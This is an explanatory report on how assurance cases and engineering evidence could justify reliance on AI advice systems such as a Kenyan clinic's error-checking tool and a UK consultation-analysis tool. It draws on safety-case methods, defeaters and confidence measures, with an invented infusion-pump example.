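# Assurance evidence for AI advice given in language, before people act on it

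## What AI advice is and why it needs assurance before anyone acts

AI advice is text that an AI system produces for a person who has a decision to make. It usually comes from a language model, an AI model that responds to text with text. The advice may be a comment, a summary, a warning or a recommendation, and the reader can ignore it. An advice system consists of the language model, its instructions, the documents or records it draws on, the screen where the text appears and the people who read it.

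Engineers who build aircraft, railways and medical devices often have to show a regulator that the machine will work as they claim before anyone relies on it. They use the word "assurance" for the justified confidence this produces. Much of their evidence is about what the machine itself does. AI advice has effects only through the people who read it, so evidence about the AI system is at best part of the evidence needed.

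### Three advice systems

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). While a clinician fills in the electronic record of a visit, software sends the notes to a language model, which returns comments on possible errors. In one case, a comment led the clinician to remove an antibiotic the patient did not need.

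The second system serves policymakers. When a UK government department consults the public on a proposal, it may receive more than a thousand replies in free text. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool called Consult to sort them and described it in a public transparency record, *Consult* (2025). It labels each reply as for or against the proposal, generates a list of themes and assigns the replies to them. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling". Officials see the result on a dashboard and use it as a starting point for their report. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* page, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

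In a chemical plant or a power station, the person reading the advice is an operator facing alarms. The AI might recommend starting a standby pump after the working pump fails, or cutting production because a heat exchanger is deteriorating. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives both as typical responses to a fault. Language-based assistants have reached real plants, but current ones mainly find and explain documents. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), Atomic Canyon's assistant answers questions from regulatory guides, technical reports and records of past operating experience. A troubleshooting assistant, which would come closer to recommending actions, was still in development in August 2026.

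### From situation to action

All three systems fit a chain of six steps.

| Step | Clinic | Consultation | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Situation | A patient arrives with symptoms | The public sends in replies | A pump fails and alarms sound |
| 2. Question put to the system | The notes typed so far, with fixed instructions | The replies, with the consultation question | Alarms and readings, with a request for help |
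| 3. Text produced | A comment on a possible error | Themes and counts | A likely cause and a recommended response |
| 4. Reader's interpretation | What the clinician takes the comment to mean | What officials now believe the public thinks | The operator's picture of the fault |
| 5. Decision | Diagnosis and treatment | What to report or propose | Which response to make |
| 6. Action | The patient starts treatment | The department publishes or changes a policy | The standby pump starts |

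Things can go wrong at any point between the question and the decision, in ways that the text alone does not reveal. In the clinic, the software assembles the question from the notes, so a symptom that the clinician has not yet recorded cannot influence the comment. It is even harder to tell from the text whether a reader mistook a tentative suggestion for a firm one or never opened it.

### Where the usual safeguards act

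Conventional safeguards mostly act late in this chain. An interlock blocks a dangerous physical state regardless of what anyone has decided, for example by shutting a valve when pressure passes a limit. Process plants have independent safety systems that do this. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that these systems protect against specified hazardous conditions but do not necessarily determine the best response to a fault. The operator typically has to choose that response before the protective shutdown. In their simulated plant, which had eleven such protective functions, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when their AI agents did not intervene. They also note that an AI agent can identify a fault correctly and still recommend a step that hastens the shutdown. An interlock would limit the damage in that case, but only after the advice had failed. Interlocks also do not respond to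 a wrong diagnosis or a skewed summary of public opinion.

Approval checks a change at the point of decision. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), a joint guide to AI in industrial control from the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), suggests feeding AI recommendations into a plant's existing change management process. Someone then reviews the proposed change before it goes ahead, but may see little of how the proposer came to favour it.

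Legal protections often apply at the point of decision. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that the EU AI Act's right to explanation covers specified decisions, while independent approval covers specified uses such as police biometric identification. Neither provision covers how to assess material that only informs a decision. DSIT similarly says that its Consult tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions.

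Audits examine decisions after people have made them. If an organisation logs the inputs and outputs of its AI system, as the cyber security agencies advise, an auditor can recover the question and the AI's text as well as the decision, but not how the reader interpreted the text. Penda came closer than most to recovering that interpretation when it audited 100 cases from an early version of AI Consult. Its quality team compared the notes before the AI's comment, the comment itself and the final notes, and recorded how the clinician might have acted on the comment. The team still had to infer the clinician's interpretation from what changed in the notes.

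Incident reports begin with a harm that somebody has noticed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of AI Consult in which investigators reported serious adverse events, including deaths, to ethics committees and a safety board within 48 hours of learning of them. That rule is demanding, but it starts after the visit. It also depends on someone connecting the event with the advice, which is difficult when the advice omitted something the reader needed to know, because a missing warning leaves an investigator little to trace.

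The usual safeguards therefore leave three steps largely unobserved: the question, the text and the reader's interpretation.

### Assurance, claims, evidence and hazards

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that an AI system, used within the limits set for it, will do what it is meant to do and will not create unacceptable risks at any stage from design to disposal. A clinician who trusts a tool because it is quick and polite does not have assurance, because those qualities are not grounds for believing that the tool works as intended or is safe.

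A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false and needs support, such as "AI Consult warns the clinician whenever the notes contain a dangerous combination of medicines." An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. They have developed notations for setting out these arguments and methods for judging how much confidence they deserve.

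In engineering practice, evidence means any observation, measurement, analysis or record that someone offers to support a claim. Kapusta and colleagues do not define the term separately, but their examples include records of where training data came from and reports of cybersecurity tests.

A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. In the clinic, a missing allergy warning is a hazard, and the injury that may follow is the harm. The framework takes its definition of hazard from a US military safety standard but replaces the standard's list of harms with a broader notion that includes undesirable effects on society and on the outcome of a mission. This breadth is useful for advice because it covers hazards such as a dashboard that understates one group's objections, which injures nobody but can distort a public decision. Kapusta and colleagues observe that much of the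 literature on safety and risk does not address these less physical risks.

### Why a human decision does not settle the matter

A common reply to worries about AI advice is that a human makes the final decision, and this does offer some protection. A clinician can see the patient and discard a foolish comment, and the cyber security agencies list detecting AI errors among the benefits of keeping operators involved. It therefore seems reasonable to ask less of a system that advises than of one that acts alone.

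The reply treats the reader as a safeguard, however, and the claim that a safeguard works needs evidence too. According to the paper *Humanwashing* (2026), developers commonly answer concerns about AI decisions by promising a "human in the loop", but the oversight mechanisms that modern systems need are often underdeveloped or missing. Regulation can make this worse. If it exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations have an incentive to describe their systems that way without specifying what the human does.

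A reader can catch an error only by comparing the text with something else, which for Consult means the replies. DSIT expects officials to review and quality-assure the tool's output, and they can edit it. In DSIT's test, the tool took 3 minutes to process a sample that took human labellers 6 hours. Unless officials check every label, which would take up the time the tool is meant to save, they are relying on some labels they haven't checked.

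The label can also shape what officials notice. Yorke gives the example of an MP who asked the prime minister in 2006 about a women's refuge in financial crisis. Human coders filed the question under law and crime. Five of eight configurations of an AI classifier agreed, and the other three chose social welfare. Both labels are reasonable, but someone who sees only the totals isn't prompted to compare them. Yorke argues that a human may keep full responsibility for the final decision and still lack a justification for relying on the system's account.

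Operators have the same problem with less time. The cyber security agencies warn that a language model can fabricate a plausible but false response, and that operators who depend too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information that the AI misses. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Among other things, they recommend training operators to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. This is sensible, but it helps only where another source exists and the operator has time to consult it.

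Adding a person to an AI system also does not reliably produce judgement as good as the better of the two. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. This average does not show that any particular tool performs badly, but it does mean that nobody can assume a human reader helps without testing for it.

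*Understanding* (2026), which draws on the principles UK nuclear regulators use to assess safety, says that people who decide whether to deploy a system or accept a risk should understand the risk well enough to make a valid decision and answer for the result. This becomes harder when AI tools generate and summarise the material these people rely on. The same seems true of a clinician or an official who must answer for a decision but may know the situation partly through the AI's advice.

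### The clinic tool in more detail

AI Consult shows that much of an advice system lies outside the model. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who treat patients of every age after three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Clinicians had to press a button to run the first version of the tool, from February 2024, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Since January 2025 the tool has run in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a key field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the model everything recorded so far, with instructions that contain local context, a summary of clinical guidelines and worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

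Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical issue, and the clinician must view and acknowledge the message before continuing. The clinician may then accept, modify or disregard the suggestion.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, Korom and colleagues report, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back. The check now runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field, so that the advice comes before the treatment plan is settled. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and accepted that slower reasoning models might handle difficult cases better.

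The choice of thresholds between colours also affects safety. In early testing, the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but acting on every alert would have required clinicians to change their note-keeping too much, so Penda set a more lenient threshold for them. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert. A clinician who sees no red alert therefore can't conclude that nothing is wrong, only that the model found nothing above a threshold that Penda set partly to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

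### Relying on advice before its results are known

Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a Kenyan clinician, credits AI Consult with helping her catch a boy's condition. Without it, she said, "That child would have just gone home." She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

The story is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to how far people should rely on the next comment, because results can be good or bad whatever the quality of the advice. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* concludes that people should judge a decision beforehand, by the premises and standards that justify it, since its outcome is an unreliable measure of its quality. The problem is acute in primary care, where most patients do well anyway. The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, and only about 2% of patients in each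 had a treatment failure within 14 days, so most comments would have preceded a good result whether or not they were sound.

The specialist's confirmation also came too late to help Njeri, who had to decide based on the child in front of her, her own notes and a few lines of text from a language model. What evidence could justify relying on such advice before its results are known?

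## How an assurance case is structured

Engineers often have to approve a machine before it has run long enough to show whether they were right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of commercial aircraft in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that no aircraft of a given type will ever suffer one, which means no more than about one per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need to run the system for about 115,000 years. They can approve aircraft sooner because they combine a feasible amount of testing with good reasons to believe that the design contains few or no critical faults. An assurance case sets out those reasons so that others can check them.

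ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on systems and software assurance, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim and includes the argument, the evidence and any explicit assumptions. A folder of test reports does not meet this definition, because it leaves the reader to work out what the tests prove.

### A small case: the alarm on an infusion pump

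An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. If the pump runs too fast, the patient may receive an overdose, so the pump has an alarm for over-delivery. Suppose that a manufacturer wants to argue that this alarm works. (The case here is invented, and a real one would be much longer.)

The top claim is "When the pump over-delivers, its alarm brings a nurse in time to prevent harm." The context defines the claim's terms and where it applies. Here, over-delivery means a flow at least 20% above the set rate, the setting is an adult hospital ward, and the drugs are those on the manufacturer's approved list. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without supporting it. Here, the assumption is that no drug on the list can harm a patient within the first five minutes of over-delivery. A reviewer may well want evidence for that, and can ask for it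 because the assumption is written down.

The strategy is the reasoning that connects the top claim to smaller claims, called subclaims. The manufacturer chooses to follow the order of events, from the fault to the nurse's response.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor detects over-delivery within 30 seconds | Bench tests with 400 deliberately induced over-deliveries |
| The alarm sounds within 2 seconds of detection | Software test records and an independent review of the code |
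| A nurse who hears the alarm stops the infusion within 3 minutes | A trial with 30 nurses in a mock ward |

The times add up to just over three and a half minutes, which is within the five-minute limit, but no subclaim states that a nurse hears the alarm. The manufacturer has assumed this without writing it down. On a real ward, a nurse may not hear the alarm if a door is closed or the volume has been turned down for the night. The top claim is then false, even though every subclaim is true and all the evidence is genuine. Further trials in the mock ward would not expose the problem if the nurses always stand near the pump.

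The manufacturer could repair the case by adding a fourth subclaim, that a nurse anywhere on the ward hears the alarm within one minute, and testing it at night with the doors closed. If the test fails, the manufacturer has to change the pump itself, perhaps so that it sends the alarm to the nurses' station.

### Origins and notations

Safety cases developed in hazardous industries, and Britain relied on them especially heavily. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit a safety case to the regulator. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the idea of a "structured safety case" to the 1970s. Such a case required an argument explaining how the design, checks and tests combine to make the system safe. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise the argument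 around claims and evidence.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had already separated the parts of everyday arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his model, a person supports a claim with data and relies on a warrant, a rule that permits the move from data to claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant fails. In the pump case, the results from the mock ward are the data, and the warrant is that nurses on a real ward will behave as the nurses on the mock ward did.

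Two notations for drawing these arguments became standard. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis there, *Arguing Safety* (1998), developed it into a method, with reusable argument patterns and rules for building arguments. The consultancy Adelard, which Robin Bloomfield co-founded, developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE).

| Part of the case | GSN | CAE |
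|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal, in a rectangle | Claim, in an oval |
| Reasoning that joins claims | Strategy, in a parallelogram | Argument, in a rounded rectangle |
| Evidence | Solution, in a circle | Evidence, in a rectangle |
| Context and assumptions | Separate symbols attached to a goal or strategy | Usually part of a claim, or a claim marked as an assumption |

An engineer can usually translate a case from one notation to the other. GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, which may prompt authors to write these down, but neither notation can show an assumption that nobody has noticed.

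### Whether subclaims must guarantee the claim

An argument step is deductive if the claim must be true whenever its subclaims are, and inductive if the subclaims only make the claim likely. The original pump case was inductive at best, and Bloomfield and Rushby observed in 2020 that steps in real cases often are. They want every step in the finished case to be deductive, since any gap between subclaims and claim may hide a safety flaw.

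Their main tool for this is the side-claim, which states the condition under which the subclaims together establish the claim. For a case that works through a list of hazards, the side-claim is that the list is complete. For the pump, it would be that nothing else has to happen between the over-delivery and the nurse's response. Anyone trying to support that side-claim would have to go through the events one by one, and would probably notice that a nurse has to hear the alarm. Early in a design, engineers may not yet know how to close a gap, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it visibly unsupported.

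In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) start from the view that arguments about real systems are defeasible, meaning that new information can always overturn the conclusion. For example, someone may infer that Tweety can fly because it is a bird, then learn that it is a penguin. Similarly, an engineer can deal with every known design error in a keypad and still miss an unknown one.

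The two groups disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a case are only plausible, and that the conclusion is therefore only plausible too. Both groups also record the same doubt about whether the list is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby as a side-claim that needs support, and Goodenough and colleagues as a reason for doubt that needs removing. Neither group can prove that a list is complete. Insisting on deduction still seems useful because it forces someone to ask at every step whether the list is complete, but it depends on that person answering honestly.

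### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, aims for "indefeasible" confidence. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) explains this as having considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. This is very demanding, and in practice engineers using the framework need to address all credible doubts, not all conceivable ones.

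The framework restricts arguments to a few kinds of step. Engineers can split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, calculate one claim from others, or bring in evidence. They can also reuse arguments that others have already reviewed, such as a general argument for what a certain type of testing proves. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes that standards bodies publish such arguments instead of guidelines.

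Evidence enters the case in two stages. A "measured" claim states what the evidence is, and a "useful" claim states what it means for the system. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because the count covered only planes that had survived, it measured where a plane could take damage and still get home, rather than where it most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no holes.

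To judge how strongly evidence supports a useful claim, Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures. Let P(C) be the probability that an assessor gives to claim C beforehand, and P(C | E) the probability after seeing evidence E. Both are personal judgements. A measure due to the economist John Maynard Keynes compares them:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

The result is zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim. This prevents an assessor from crediting the evidence with confidence they already had. Suppose an expert goes from neutral about a claim to confident in it, which Bloomfield and Rushby represent as probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The measure, using logarithms to base 10, is log (0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm", but a claim that starts at 0.5 can never score above about 0.30, because its probability can at most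 double. The score therefore depends on the starting probability as well as the evidence, and means little to someone who does not know that probability.

Another measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, tests whether the evidence can tell the claim apart from its opposite:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

In the pump case, let C be the missing claim that a nurse on a real ward hears the alarm, and let E be the good result from the mock ward. The nurses in the trial stood near the pump, so they would have done equally well whether or not a closed door blocks the sound on a real ward. If the assessor puts the probability of E at 0.9 both when C is true and when it is false, the ratio is 1 and the measure is 0, so the trial has no weight for C, however many nurses took part. Now suppose a test succeeds on a working ward at night, with the doors closed.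 If the probability of that result is 0.9 when C is true and 0.1 when it is false, the measure is log 9, or about 0.95.

The same mathematics helps engineers decide what evidence to collect next. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given the first piece alone but likely if the claim is true. After 400 successful bench tests of the pump's sensor, another success would add little because engineers already expect it. A different method, such as an analysis of the sensor's design, could still reveal something new.

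Assessors don't need to use numbers. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby advised against numerical values in most cases and recommended judgements such as low, medium and high. Most of the benefit seems to come from having to ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may be false or an argument step may fail. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a case where no nurse responded to an over-delivery on a ward. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the bench tests having used an older sensor. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the mock-ward results are genuine, but the mock ward was too quiet for them to apply elsewhere.

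*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers should handle such objections. A reviewer may attach a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of the case. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Somebody must then investigate whether the doubt is justified. If it is, the engineers must change the argument and possibly the system. If it is a false alarm, they refute it with a separate argument and evidence, which they can keep in the case for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

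Their worked example is an electrician's claim that a newly installed light is OK. The electrician argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that a part may work now but fail soon. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but has no answer yet for the switch or the wiring, so the top claim remains unsupported. The objection also shows that "OK" was too vague, and that the claim should have stated how long the light is meant to last.

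Some engineers use eliminative argumentation, in which they start with the statement "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason it might be true. Assurance 2.0 allows this, although Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument with defeaters attached.

Engineers cannot remove every defeater. They may accept one as a residual doubt if they can show that its risk is too small to matter, given how likely they are to be wrong about it and the worst that could follow. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four levels. Engineers must not accept a "significant" risk. A "minor" risk is tolerable alone but could add up with others, so ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. A group of minor risks is "manageable" if their total is acceptable. Risks are "negligible" if they don't matter even in large numbers, as with warnings about programming style. The pump's manufacturer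 might accept the small chance that two separate loudspeakers fail at once, but could hardly accept that nurses cannot hear the alarm through a door.

A team under pressure may dismiss doubts too quickly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends a written record for each defeater, with the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the potential impact. Reviewers can then audit a dismissal and reopen the question if circumstances change.

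### Counting the doubts that engineers have resolved

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim by counting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. With n defeaters identified and i of them eliminated, confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". They call this a Baconian probability, though it does not estimate the chance that the claim is true. The name refers to Francis Bacon, who proposed establishing theories by eliminating the reasons they might be false.

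Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. They identify six reasons for doubt:

- the review may have covered an outdated design
- the review process may have been deficient
- the logs may be inaccurate
- there may have been too few trials
- the users may have been atypical
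- the conditions of use may have been atypical

They treat the first four as eliminated, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

The count is easy to explain, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A team could move from 4|6 to 14|16 by raising and answering ten easy doubts while the two that matter remain open. *Defeater Cards* lists "confidence-inflating" defeaters among the things that undermine the evaluation of assurance cases. Goodenough and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by saying the total is not very interesting and directing attention to the doubts that remain. The list of those doubts is more useful than the score. For the keypad, it shows that nobody has yet ruled out trouble with ordinary users in ordinary conditions.

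Assurance 2.0 does not give this kind of partial credit. The keypad claim would stay unsupported until the engineers either answered the two open defeaters or justified accepting them as residual doubts. This rule is safer for deciding whether to approve a system, but the count may be more helpful for tracking progress.

### What practitioners do

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, mostly about safety, in industries including cars, defence and rail. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often based on published standards. Only two had applied a numerical method to a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

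The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Diemert has published on eliminative argumentation, which may have made users of defeaters easier to find.

"Review" covered a wide range of activities. Five participants described checking step by step whether the argument's premises support each conclusion. They usually contrasted this with lighter checks of spelling, notation or style. One participant thought the field puts too much faith in peer review.

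One participant gave the most encouraging account of defeaters. Their organisation had already produced a safety case for each release of its product, but the first time the team searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, and around a dozen were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that writing a safety case is quite different from testing it. Participants also said they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, and some feared that leaving resolved ones in the document would invite criticism from readers who did not know the method.

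### Confirmation bias and cases written for approval

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to be approved, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what they already believe. Outside pressure can add to this bias. Twelve of 19 practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they prepared cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract. Twelve also said they wanted to set out the argument in a structured way, so at least five gave both reasons.

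The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had been finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the design flaws behind the fire. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The analysis left many hazards open or unclassified.

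Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and to have them written with the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. As remedies, they present the search for defeaters and the use of confirmation measures, which make assessors consider the opposite of each claim. They also suggest asking a separate team to write a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the people who challenge an AI developer's safety case include some from outside the company.

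These remedies are sensible, but the evidence for them is still mostly experience and testimony. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby themselves wrote that the best ways to find and manage defeaters need further evaluation. A team that believes its system is "safe anyway" can also fill in a defeater log carelessly.

### Numbers without an empirical footing

Decision-makers want to know how confident they should be in the top claim, and several researchers have tried to calculate this. A simple method is to multiply together the confidence in each component of the argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a case that an AI model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the total to reach 95%. They thought such high figures would be very hard to justify for judgements about an uncertain future.

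In the pump case, multiplying confidences also gives a higher score to a case that omits a subclaim. If the manufacturer is 95% confident in each of the three original subclaims and treats them as independent, the result is 86%. Adding the missing claim that a nurse hears the alarm, at 50% confidence, lowers it to 43%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this effect in their 2024 paper and relied on the separate check that each step is deductive to catch the gap.

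In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the claim. When two independent methods check the same thing, they multiply the doubts. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and that automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The engineers then multiply this by their confidence that the two methods are adequate and independent. If that is 90%, the final figure is about 89.5%, which is lower than the figure from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a second method adds little when its independence is in doubt. They also offer a more cautious formula for the same situation, which takes the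 higher of the two original figures, here 95%.

The most thorough criticism came from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who examined 12 earlier methods and found that all could produce implausible results. In one example, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would give 0.009% here, and that they would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating anything.

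This answers the criticism of the formulas well, but it leaves open where the inputs come from. Some practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed thought that a number with no basis in reality is worse than none, because people outside the field may trust it. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident that a system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove it. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the inputs. That would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate.

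Avoiding numbers also has drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, before which officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not capture engineers' serious concerns. They think the numbers are useful mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak parts. That seems right for the pump, where even a rough estimate for the missing claim would show the manufacturer where to work next. A figure meant to stand on its own needs more evidence. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster whose sunny forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, but the maker of a new pump usually has no such record to check.

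## Kinds of evidence used for engineered systems

The maker of the infusion pump had bench tests, a code review and a trial with nurses. Each supports a different kind of claim and depends on different conditions. Engineers commonly group their evidence into inspection and review, analysis, demonstration, testing, records of the development process, and operating experience. The categories vary slightly between standards, but the activities are much the same in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

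### Inspection and review

In an inspection, people examine a product, or the documents that describe it, without running the product. An inspector might check that the pump's loudspeaker is the part named on the drawing. In a code review, programmers read the software and compare it with its specification, which states what the software must do. In more formal reviews, each reader uses a checklist and prepares alone before a meeting to log faults for the author to fix.

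Reviewers can find faults that a test would rarely trigger, such as a pump alarm that fails only when the pump's clock passes midnight. They can also start before there is anything to test. But they can't tell how often the system will fail, and a review that finds nothing is ambiguous, because the software may be sound or tired reviewers may have missed its faults. Some teams plant known faults to see how many the reviewers catch.

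Reviewers also need to be independent of the authors, who tend to read what they meant to write. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) quotes the safety principles for UK nuclear plants, under which a team independent of the supplier should check both the finished software and the process that produced it.

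### Analysis of hazards, code and proofs

Analysis means using a description of a system to work out how it would behave. Hazard analysts look for ways the system could contribute to harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part of the design. For the pump, "more flow" leads to an overdose and "reverse flow" to blood entering the tube. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a harmful event and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

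Hazard analysis has to be repeated because safety measures bring hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which can itself fail and so needs its own analysis. They consider hazard analysis and the checking of safety requirements among the hardest and most failure-prone parts of safety engineering. In their account, software-related accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not address a hazard, and none from software that failed to meet its requirements. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, flight control software pushed the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. The safety requirements had not addressed this hazard, so checking the software against them would not have revealed the problem.

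A good hazard analysis shows that people who know the system and its surroundings searched systematically for hazards and that each hazard they found has a response, though they may have missed some.

Other analysts examine the software itself. They use static analysis tools to check code without running it, for instance to find a possible division by zero. With formal proof, they write the specification mathematically and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input, whereas testing samples only some inputs. The proof still depends on the specification being right.

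*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case from a chemical plant where a computer controlled a reactor. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after it had opened a valve to add catalyst. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to mean settings such as the valve's position. The valve stayed open and the reactor overheated, even though a correctness proof based on the programmers' reading would have succeeded.

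A proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and on the software tools used to check the proof. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, an assessor has to judge case by case how far to trust a proof.

### Demonstration

In a demonstration, engineers operate the system to show that it can do a task, usually in front of a customer or regulator and without detailed measurement. The pump's manufacturer might make it deliver too much and let a hospital's buyers hear the alarm. Aircraft makers fill a cabin with volunteers and show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

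A demonstration can show that something is possible, and it often exposes misunderstandings about what the customer wanted. It is weak evidence of how often the system works, because there are few trials and the presenter usually chooses the conditions. It is stronger evidence when someone else sets the conditions in advance, as regulators do for aircraft evacuation demonstrations.

### Records of the development process

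Developers keep records of requirements, design decisions, reviews, test results, staff training and changes. Configuration management, which tracks exactly which version of each part belongs to the system, is essential. Without it, nobody can tell whether a test report is about the pump on sale or an earlier one. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a minimum requirement for trusting any system.

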